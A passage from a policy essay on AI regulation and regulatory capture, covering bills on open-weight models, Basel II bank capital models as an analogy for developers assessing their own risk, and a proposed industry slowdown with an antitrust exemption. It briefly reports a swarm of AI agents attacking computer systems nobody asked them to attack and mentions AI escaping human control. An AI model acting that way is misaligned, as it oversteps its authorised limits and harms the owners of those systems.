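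The FRONTIER Act doesn't exempt open-weight models. Any developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on a frontier model by the time it released the weights, which is feasible. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop deploying a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would cover modified versions. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. Someone who had downloaded the model independently could apparently keep using it.

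Other bills would be harder on open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US tech policy roundup* (2026). If this applied to copies outside the developer's control, it would repeat the mistake in early versions of SB 1047. A Senate bill from 2025 would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system. "Deploy" includes releasing an open-source system, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

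The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would pause the most advanced development until a new department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval for each deployment. Because approving an open-weight model would be irreversible, an official might reasonably reject one even if they would approve a hosted model with the same abilities.

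### Have the leaders really asked for a moat?

Ball argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He doesn't count cases, and his example is Amazon, which turned existing law to its advantage. He is more worried about lobbying from outside the industry. Lawyers, doctors or teachers could press a powerful AI regulator to restrict products that compete with their work, and a licensing agency would give them a single place to do so.

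The record on AI partly supports him. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as did many open-source developers. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In the EU, too, the requests in the known lobbying papers were for lighter duties. Altman's 2023 proposal is the clearest exception, and OpenAI later abandoned it.

In July 2026, when the US government was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, describes Anthropic as the only major lab that didn't sign. Anthropic said it opposed a blanket ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic's conditions would remove what makes the models good. Anthropic has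 never released an open-weight model, so it would lose little from strict conditions and might gain customers. It also sells itself on safety, and its stated position may be sincere.

The safety case for restricting some open-weight models doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If open models are about four months behind closed ones, a hacking ability that a closed developer keeps behind safeguards today may be available to download by next spring, with safeguards that anyone can remove. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of frontier open-weight models probably still outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with later models. A purely American restriction would remove little of the danger, since people could still download Chinese models, and it might hold back American challengers.

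### Telling a safety reason from a competitive one

It helps to compare the danger a company describes with the models it wants to restrict. A safety rule should depend on what a model can do, including how much it helps an attacker who already has a search engine and older models. If a developer asked for limits on open models that were no more useful to an attacker than ones people had downloaded a year earlier, its safety argument would be weak. Trials could measure the added help by giving people the same task with and without the new model.

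A company's response to alternatives to closed models is also revealing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model remained ignorant of the subject even after extensive retraining on such text, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons should be willing to discuss whether filtering the training data, combined with testing, would be enough. A developer that rejects every alternative should have to explain what danger remains.

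Once a licensing system is running, its records are the best evidence. They should show how long each applicant waited, who objected, what the reasons were and whether small developers failed more often than large ones with equally risky models. Anyone could see the airline board's 79 unsuccessful applications. The White House's reviews can't be checked this way while the framework remains secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it still was.

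## When firms' own measurements become the rule: bank capital under Basel II

Basel II, the international banking rules that regulators agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate how risky their own loans were. Those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. This left part of the judgement to the firms, whereas officials who license airlines or AI models judge each application themselves.

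### What bank capital is for

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, as opposed to money it has borrowed from depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank lends €100 million, using €92 million of borrowed money and €8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank can't pay back everything it owes.

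Governments set a minimum level of capital for banks because shareholders often want a bank to hold less than would be safe for everyone else. The same profit is a higher return on €4 million of capital than on €8 million, borrowed money has tax advantages, and governments tend to rescue large banks that fail.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, negotiates international minimums for bank capital. In 2004 its members all came from rich countries. Its agreements aren't treaties, and they bind a country's banks only when that country writes them into its own rules.

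The Committee's first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a fixed weight, such as 0% for rich countries' government bonds and 100% for loans to companies. A loan to a struggling company needed no more capital than a loan to a sound one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to lend to the riskier company.

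### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Basel II offered two ways to set the weights. Under the standard method, they depend on ratings from outside agencies, and a company without a rating normally keeps the 100% weight, according to the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*. Under the internal method, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates each borrower's chance of default. An advanced version also lets the bank estimate how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

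The Committee wrote the formula that turns these estimates into capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives it in this form, slightly rearranged here:

*K* = [*LGD* × *N*(*G*(*PD*) / √(1 − *R*) + √(*R* / (1 − *R*)) × *G*(0.999)) − *PD* × *LGD*] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*)

- *K* is the capital required, as a share of what the borrower would owe at default.
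- *PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year.
- *LGD*, or loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose.
- *M* is the loan's maturity in years.
- *R* measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the wider economy. For large companies it is almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × *PD*).
- *b* sets how much extra capital longer loans need. It equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)².
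- *N* is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value.
- *G* is the inverse of *N*, so it turns a probability back into a value.
- 0.999 is the confidence level. In theory, losses should exceed the bank's provisions and capital in only one year in a thousand.

A €100 million loan to an unrated company might have a *PD* of 0.25%, an *LGD* of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The term with *N* converts the 0.25% default rate of a normal year into 6.4% for a terrible one. Losing 45% of the debt on those defaults would cost the bank 2.89% of the loan. The formula subtracts the 0.11% that the bank should expect to lose in a normal year, which it should cover from income or provisions. The maturity adjustment then raises the remaining 2.77% to 3.96%.

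The bank therefore needs €3.96 million of capital, compared with €8 million under the standard method. Dividing 3.96% by the 8% minimum gives a risk weight of about 49%. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists the weights for other default estimates, and multiplying a weight by 8% gives the capital required as a share of the loan.

| Bank's estimate of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
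|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €3.96 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 2.00% | 114.86% | €9.19 million |

Small changes in the estimated probability of default affect required capital most for the safest borrowers. Lowering the estimate from 0.25% to 0.10% saves about €1.6 million of capital, while an equal cut from 2.00% to 1.85% saves only about €0.2 million.

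Estimates for safe borrowers are also the hardest to check. A bank with 1,000 borrowers whose true default rate is 0.25% should see two or three defaults a year. If it reports a rate of 0.10%, it is predicting one. But even if 0.10% were correct, three or more defaults would occur in about 8% of years by chance. Borrowers also tend to default together in recessions, so a supervisor may need many years of records to show that the estimate is too low.

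### Who asked for it

The main advocate of internal ratings was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby group for large international banks. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that these banks captured Basel II because they reached the regulators first.

The IIF began pressing for greater use of banks' own risk measurements in 1997, before the Committee had announced its review. Regulators were initially sceptical. In 1998 Bank of England economists warned of "significant hurdles", because internal ratings were hard for outsiders to examine, and the Committee's first consultation paper in 1999 discussed the idea in a few paragraphs. By mid-2000, after more lobbying, every member of the Committee supported the idea, and its working group on credit risk was collaborating informally with the IIF. The second draft, in 2001, set out the method in detail.

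Smaller banks joined the debate only after that draft appeared. An executive at an American association of community banks told Lall that the modelling approach was "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China also objected that the plan suited large banks in rich countries, but the Committee made only minor changes to the credit rules before 2004. Lall attributes the IIF's early start to personal ties, including a friendship between its managing director and the Committee's chairman. The Committee met in private, and national legislatures rarely examined its technical rules closely enough to reject them.

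Unlike in most accusations of capture, the rule-makers in this case had publicly set a standard for themselves. In 1999 the Committee said the new accord should at least maintain the overall level of capital and make competition between banks more equal. Later impact studies predicted otherwise. According to Lall, an American study found that requirements would fall by 15.5% on average for banks using the advanced method. A 2006 international study predicted a fall of up to 26.7% for such banks and a 1.7% rise for banks using the standard method.

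Part of the reduction was deliberate, since the Committee wanted to reward banks for adopting better risk management. To keep total capital broadly stable, it planned to multiply the internal method's results by a provisional factor of 1.06. It also set temporary floors. In 2009, for example, the requirement for a bank using internal ratings couldn't fall below 80% of its requirement under the 1988 accord.

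The treatment of securitisations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, is harder to defend. In 1999 the Committee proposed a 20% weight for bonds with the top credit rating. After lobbying by the IIF and a securitisation trade group, the weight fell to 7% for banks using the advanced method but stayed at 20% for banks on the standard method. A large bank could therefore hold €100 million of these bonds with €0.56 million of capital, while a small bank needed €1.6 million for the same bonds. Both weights depended on an outside agency's rating, so better internal models don't explain the gap.

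### Access without certain influence

The political scientist Kevin Young is more cautious than Lall. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young 2012) draws on archives and interviews with people involved in these negotiations, and finds that the lobbyists' unprecedented access to the Committee didn't always bring influence. It also finds that when they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter.

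Lall's evidence is weaker on how often the banks succeeded. He compares what the industry requested with what it got on four issues in Basel II, and it won on all four, so the comparison can't give a success rate. Even on internal ratings, the banks got less than they wanted. They had asked regulators to recognise their credit risk models, but the Committee accepted only their estimates and put them through its own formula. That formula ignores how well a particular bank's loans are diversified, which more advanced models would take into account.

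The two accounts may be easier to reconcile than they look. Young's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether lobbying succeeded. The businesses with the most reason to object to internal ratings weren't yet involved when the Committee decided on them. The banks may therefore have succeeded on this issue even if their lobbying was usually less successful.

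Banks may also have influenced the rules through their national regulators. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records to compare regulators' positions on Basel II and its successor, Basel III, with those of banks. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. The regulator might have been following the bank, or both might have seen the same threat to the national economy.

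By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence for capture is stronger for Basel II than for the EU code on AI. Basel II had a stated public aim, a measured departure from that aim, and a documented campaign that preceded the change. It is uncertain how far regulators would have moved without the campaign, since nearly everyone agreed the 1988 weights were too crude. If this was capture, it was the kind that weakens regulation, since the banks sought lower requirements for themselves. The harm to small banks seems to have been a side effect.

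### What happened to the estimates

The best test of the internal method comes from Germany, which introduced it in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines loans of at least €1.5 million in the central bank's credit register. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the method, but they made about half the loans.

The 45 banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank might therefore estimate default risk for two similar groups of loans while only one group's estimates affected how much capital it had to hold. The researchers could also compare two banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year, when only one of the banks could reduce its required capital by predicting a low risk.

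Banks' estimates of default risk were 22–29% lower for loans where the estimates affected capital. From 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default risk of 1.8% for these loans, but actual yearly default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans still on the standard method, the same banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high.

Banks underestimated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks than other banks did for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans.

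This doesn't prove that bankers lied, because honest mistakes could produce the same pattern. A bank whose model underestimates a company's risk will offer it a cheaper loan and is more likely to win its business, so the loans a bank ends up with may be the ones it has misjudged. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they had moved to the internal method, which suggests they knew the risk was greater, although the interest figures cover only a small part of the sample.

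Supervisors had approved all of these models. They examined the models one at a time, with too few defaults per model to reveal a pattern, and they didn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to those models too.

International evidence is consistent with the German results, though less precise. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After banks got approval to use internal ratings, their average risk weight fell from 51.5% to 48.6%. That raised a typical bank's reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

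A fall in risk weights could also mean that banks had switched to safer loans or measured risk better. Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to control for loan type, but few banks published enough detail, and one version of the test no longer showed a clear effect in that small sample. The pattern across banks is better evidence. Risk weights fell most at poorly capitalised banks and in countries where supervisors had to oversee many banks using internal ratings. They fell less where outside auditing was strict. Among poorly capitalised banks that later failed or needed rescuing, those using internal ratings had reported falling risk beforehand.

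In response to such criticism, a Europe Economics study for a European banking trade association cites a Basel Committee estimate that 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. The estimate is a fair answer to the claim that the weights are meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether they are too low. If every bank halved its risk estimates, the differences between banks could still be genuine.

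Smaller banks were also at a disadvantage. In Germany, the banks that adopted internal ratings increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. In a theoretical model, *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (2011), Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found that small banks might benefit if every bank used internal ratings. But when banks can choose, and only large ones can afford internal ratings, large banks gain a cost advantage. Tougher competition then pushes small banks towards riskier lending, which may increase risk across the banking system.

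### A floor, eventually

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee raised minimum capital ratios but kept internal models. When it later proposed limits on the models, the IIF warned of a "material impact" on lending in an 83-page letter, Treasury & Risk (2016) reported.

In December 2017 the Committee agreed an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard method would give, whatever its own models produce. For a bank whose loans were all like the €100 million one above, the floor would raise the requirement from €3.96 million to €5.8 million per loan. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, though it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

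The floor was due to start in 2022 and take full effect in 2027. The Committee postponed both dates by a year because of the pandemic, and governments then delayed it further. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and Britain plans to start in January 2027, both aiming for the full 72.5% in 2030. American regulators proposed their version of the wider reforms in 2023, then began reworking it after banks campaigned against it.

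The EU also softened the floor. Until the end of 2032, banks can calculate it using a weight of 65% instead of 100% for unrated companies whose chance of default is no more than 0.5%. For the example loan, this lowers the floor from €5.8 million to about €3.8 million, roughly what the bank's own estimate produced under Basel II. The bank itself estimates the company's chance of default, so a limit on banks' estimates now depends partly on those estimates.

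### Developers that measure their own danger

AI developers that signed the Seoul commitments have more freedom than these banks had. The Committee fixed the formula and the confidence level, and banks supplied the estimates. A developer can choose both the test and the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous.

Banks and AI developers have similar incentives to understate risk. A bank that reports a high risk needs more capital, and a developer that reports a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. In Germany, the errors were largest where a low estimate saved the most. For a developer with a single danger threshold, the equivalent place to look is just below it, where a slightly higher score could have triggered these requirements. If several models in a row scored just below the threshold, that would justify a second test by someone else,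 though it wouldn't prove manipulation.

AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk are harder to check than banks' estimates of credit risk. Companies default every year, so supervisors and researchers could eventually compare banks' predictions with what happened. Nobody has a similar record of catastrophes caused by AI. If the risk of one were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one, and even at 5% a year the chance would be 60%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore reveal little about which developer had been too optimistic. Smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, can provide some evidence, but only if companies report them.

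AI tests have the advantage that someone else can repeat them. Nobody can rerun a year of loan defaults, but a government institute can give the same model the same test and compare its score with the developer's. Bank supervisors tried something similar in 2010, when Britain's Financial Services Authority asked several banks to assess an identical set of loans. As Mariathasan and Merrouche note, the banks' models produced a wide range of capital requirements. Repeating an AI test would expose a developer that had tested carelessly or reported selectively. It wouldn't show whether the test measures the right danger, or whether the developer has set its threshold too high.

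## Judging a slowdown agreed among the leading developers

In autumn 2026 the leading AI developers began asking for permission to agree among themselves to improve their products more slowly, which competition law normally forbids. If car makers agreed to hold back better engines, regulators would call it a cartel, an agreement between competitors to compete less. The developers argue that their products are dangerous enough to justify an exception. They may be right, but an agreement that protects the public could also spare its members from competing.

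### Amodei's plan, from agreement to law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. His September plan has three steps:

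1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer lets outside assessors check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
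3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second step raises the cartel question, which is harder to avoid because Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

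His November sequel proposes a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government or licensed private testers examine models and can block internal training as well as releases.
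- Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60–90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.
- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security haven't improved to match.

### OpenAI's threshold

On about 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction.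 A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68–0.70.

This measure can treat equally good models differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(*p*) add up to 800 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,150 scores 0.70 and appears to have reached the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI researchers replied that this was easy to correct and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would help. But the choice of unit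 could have decided which company had to stop, and few people outside the industry would have noticed.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed staged limits on AI's capability relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.

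### Who supports a slowdown

According to Parekh, four chief executives backed Amodei's first essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the slowdown | Was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public |
| OpenAI | Supports it and proposes thresholds | Close enough to the lead to lose ground if it slows alone |
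| Google DeepMind | Supports it | A leading developer whose parent also owns part of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Supports it | Owns part of OpenAI |
| xAI | Supports it | Behind the three leaders |
| Nvidia | Opposes it | Sells the chips that faster development needs |
| Cohere | Opposes an agreement among the leaders | Sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries |

Most of these positions match the interests of the company taking them, so they are weak evidence of sincerity. Elon Musk's support is harder to explain as self-interest, because an agreement that preserved the developers' relative positions would leave xAI behind. He may expect the agreement to be designed differently, or think the danger is real.

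### A capped rate and a capped level

Suppose a leading developer scores 100 on a capability scale and a follower scores 80. A slowdown could cap how fast both improve, or it could cap the level that either may reach before passing a safety test.

Under a rate cap of 20% a year, the leader would reach 120 after one year and the follower 96. After five years, the leader would be at about 249 and the follower at about 199. The follower would still have 80% of the leader's capability, but the absolute gap would have grown from 20 points to about 50.

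The cap also lengthens the leader's head start. If both companies had been doubling their capability every year, the follower would have reached the leader's present level in about four months without the cap. At 20% a year, it needs about fifteen months, so a customer who wants that level of capability has to buy from the leader for almost a year longer.

Whether the follower is worse off depends on what would have happened without the cap. A follower improving by 40% a year would overtake a leader improving by 25% in about two years, and a cap of 20% would prevent that. But if the leader were improving faster than the follower, the cap would stop it from pulling further ahead. Recursive self-improvement makes a widening lead more likely, since the company with the best model may also have the best tool for building the next one. A rate cap could therefore help challengers in the situation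 that worries Amodei.

A level cap usually helps followers more. If the leader must stay at 100 until it passes a test, a follower that starts at 80 and improves by 25% a year catches up after one year. If the leader passes after six months, the follower will have reached 89, closing nearly half the gap.

The leader might lose less than these numbers suggest. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers restricted in this way would keep discovering better training methods, so a leader could jump well past 100 as soon as the limit was lifted. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that developers use.

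| Proposal | Closest design | Effect on a follower |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September limits on the rate of progress | Rate cap | Can't catch up by improving faster |
| Amodei's waiting period, if everyone near the frontier waits | Rate cap | Stays about as far behind in time |
| Amodei's waiting period, if only the most capable model triggers it | Closer to a level cap | Gains up to 60–90 days per generation |
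| Amodei's November capability thresholds | Level cap | Can catch up to the threshold |
| OpenAI's common limits | Level cap | Can catch up, if the measure is fair |

The promise to preserve "commercial advantage" fits the September plan much better than the November thresholds. It can be read innocently, as a promise that no company would fall behind because it had slowed down alone. But a rate cap achieves this by protecting every company's existing rank, which a cartel of unequal firms would also want.

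Amodei's claim about the American lead depends on what Chinese developers do. If a Chinese company at 80 kept doubling its capability every year while American companies obeyed a 20% cap, it would overtake the leader in about five months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony that American models lead foreign ones by only 4–6 months. A slowdown could preserve the lead only if China joined it, or if export controls and better security slowed Chinese developers by a similar amount.

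### A cartel, or a rule with industry fathers

Aidan Gomez made his cartel accusation in an essay that Cohere published the day after Amodei's. He objects that a few dominant companies would define safety for the whole world and decide how fast the technology progresses. They would first ask governments to bend competition law, using public fear to justify the request.

Besides the credit-rating agencies, Gomez cites the exemption from competition law that Europe gave car makers in 1985. The manufacturers had argued that they needed to control who was qualified to sell and repair cars, because cars were complex and safety-critical. The exemption let them assign territories to approved dealers and keep independent resellers out. The European Commission did not substantially loosen their control over sales and repairs until 2002.

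The exemption covered each car manufacturer's contracts with its own dealers. It didn't let Volkswagen and Renault agree to delay a better car, so it is a poor precedent for a cartel between developers. It is more useful as a warning about evaluators, because companies that choose who is qualified to inspect their products can use a safety requirement to control a market. Cohere would also benefit if its larger competitors had to keep competing with each other, though that doesn't weaken the argument.

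In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Timothy Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business already controls the rules it created. This exposes a weakness in Carpenter and Moss's test, which looks for a shift in policy towards the industry. If companies write the first version and governments adopt it unchanged, there is no shift to find. An investigator then has to compare the rule with what an independent drafter would have written for the same danger.

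People outside the leading companies have also proposed a slowdown, however. Amodei acknowledges that people proposed pausing AI as early as 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense. Senator Sanders's bill would go further than Anthropic wants. The companies may have come up with particular terms, such as the 60–90 day wait, but not the idea of a slowdown itself.

Dave Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it. He expects evaluators without government backing to behave more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

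Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply to join them. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Amodei's November principles answer part of this objection, since evaluators would be required by law and testers could block a model. But the principles don't settle who pays the evaluators or whether evaluators may later work for the companies they assess.

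### What the antitrust bill would allow

American courts may treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal without considering any justification for it, and Just Security warns that a coordinated delay could be treated this way. Safety arguments do badly even when courts weigh an agreement's benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

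Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, propose an exemption. Their bill, introduced in July before Amodei's essay, would work as follows:

- Two or more companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI. Their exclusive purpose would have to be reducing listed security risks, such as biological weapons, AI that escapes human control or AI that dangerously improves itself.
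- They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for approval.
- If someone sued them, they would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose.
- The department would have to keep the notice secret.
- The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the delay would probably increase AI security risks overall.

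The exclusive-purpose standard is demanding, and requiring the companies to prove they meet it is a real safeguard. But the bill sets no time limit on a delay. Companies that met the standard could keep their agreement even if it badly damaged competition, as long as it didn't increase the security risks. Secrecy would also make it hard for challengers to discover agreements that had harmed them.

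The bill's text offers weaker protection against anticompetitive conduct than its sponsors' summary suggests. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. But the clause in the bill that rules these out applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. Price-fixing would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. It is less clear that a boycott would, because two leading developers might agree to withhold their models from a smaller company and describe this as a limit on risky use.

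The wording on delay may also have become broader during drafting. Latta's earlier House text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay, while the Senate bill expressly protects the agreements themselves.

Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely because of the bill's safeguards. Its contributors advised the bill's sponsors, but they make a good case that existing procedures are too slow, since official advice on a planned collaboration often takes months. They also note that the exemption would cover small developers, none of which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

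Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Anthropic had earlier asked regulators for guidance, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators nevertheless tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

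### The case for trusting the leaders

The leading developers have already made some sacrifices. According to Parekh, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A company that only wanted protection from competitors could have lobbied for it without pausing its own work.

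These burdens are modest, and the companies can end them at will. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, and its 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much.

Outside verification is a better reason for trust, if the evaluators can publish what they find. It can show whether a company has stopped training a model, but not whether the agreed limit was necessary or whether a looser one would have been just as safe and better for challengers.

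The danger may be real no matter who profits from the response. If a pause prevented AI agents from disabling hospitals, the public should want it even if Anthropic's shareholders gained, though their gain would be a reason to let someone other than Anthropic set the terms.

### Terms that separate a safety agreement from a cartel

European law already has a test for agreements that restrict competition. They must bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefits, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. An American exemption wouldn't excuse developers from this test in Europe. Applied to a slowdown, the same principles suggest six terms:

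1. The agreement names a specific danger and covers only models that could plausibly cause it.
2. A public authority sets the limit, after hearing from challengers, and can refuse or end the agreement because of its effect on competition.
3. The limit is a level with a published safety test, and any developer can take that test on the same terms. If a rate cap is unavoidable, companies below the frontier are exempt so that they can catch up.
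4. The restriction expires after a few months unless the authority renews it with published reasons.
5. The companies don't discuss prices, customers or access to existing models, and an official attends their meetings and keeps minutes.
6. Evaluators get their pay from a fund the companies don't control, can report directly to the authority, and must wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed.

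The September plan leaves most of these terms open. The November principles come closer to meeting them, because they put the limits into law and let testers block a model. The Schiff–Banks bill meets the first term reasonably well but does not let the Justice Department approve or refuse a delay in advance. It would take only a few lines to add an expiry date and a public version of each notice, with dangerous technical details removed. A company that wants the delay for safety would lose little by accepting both.

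## Testing the objection that global rules hold latecomers back

Most countries have no AI developer near the frontier, and some of their governments suspect that global rules would keep it that way. They object that the leaders rose without such rules and would now be pulling the ladder up behind them. This objection began as an argument about tariffs, and some of the criticism made of it then also applies to AI.

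### Where the ladder comes from

Britain protected its industries from 1721 until about 1860, more heavily than France did. When Britain preached free trade to Germany and the United States, the German economist Friedrich List complained that it was trying to "kick away the ladder" it had climbed. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), Ha-Joon Chang made the same complaint about the trade and patent rules that rich countries were urging on poor ones. He wanted the WTO to let developing countries use more tariffs and subsidies and adopt weaker patent laws.

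The main criticism, made by Douglas Irwin (2004) in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, was that today's rich countries may have grown in spite of their tariffs. The United States, for example, also had a literate population, secure property and a huge internal market. Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded, which Irwin compared to studying smoking only among people who lived long lives. Irwin added that trade rules already let governments protect selected industries to promote development.

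The objection is right that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reached the frontier without needing a licence or passing a compulsory test. But chips, capital and researchers probably helped them much more than freedom from regulation did, and a start-up in Lagos would still lack these even if no rules applied to it. A compulsory safety test also differs from a ban on tariffs because it would constrain the leaders too. Britain gave up little when it abandoned tariffs its factories no longer needed, but the leading AI developers would have to test models that can do far more damage than their early ones could.

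The objection is more convincing for copyright, because a latecomer that has to pay for its training data faces a cost that the leaders avoided at first. Some leaders are paying now. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chang's argument that poor countries shouldn't have to build costly institutions too quickly also applies to AI. Rich countries took decades to build their central banks and regulators, and a treaty that made every member run its own AI testing institute would go against that advice.

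### Seats, access and duties

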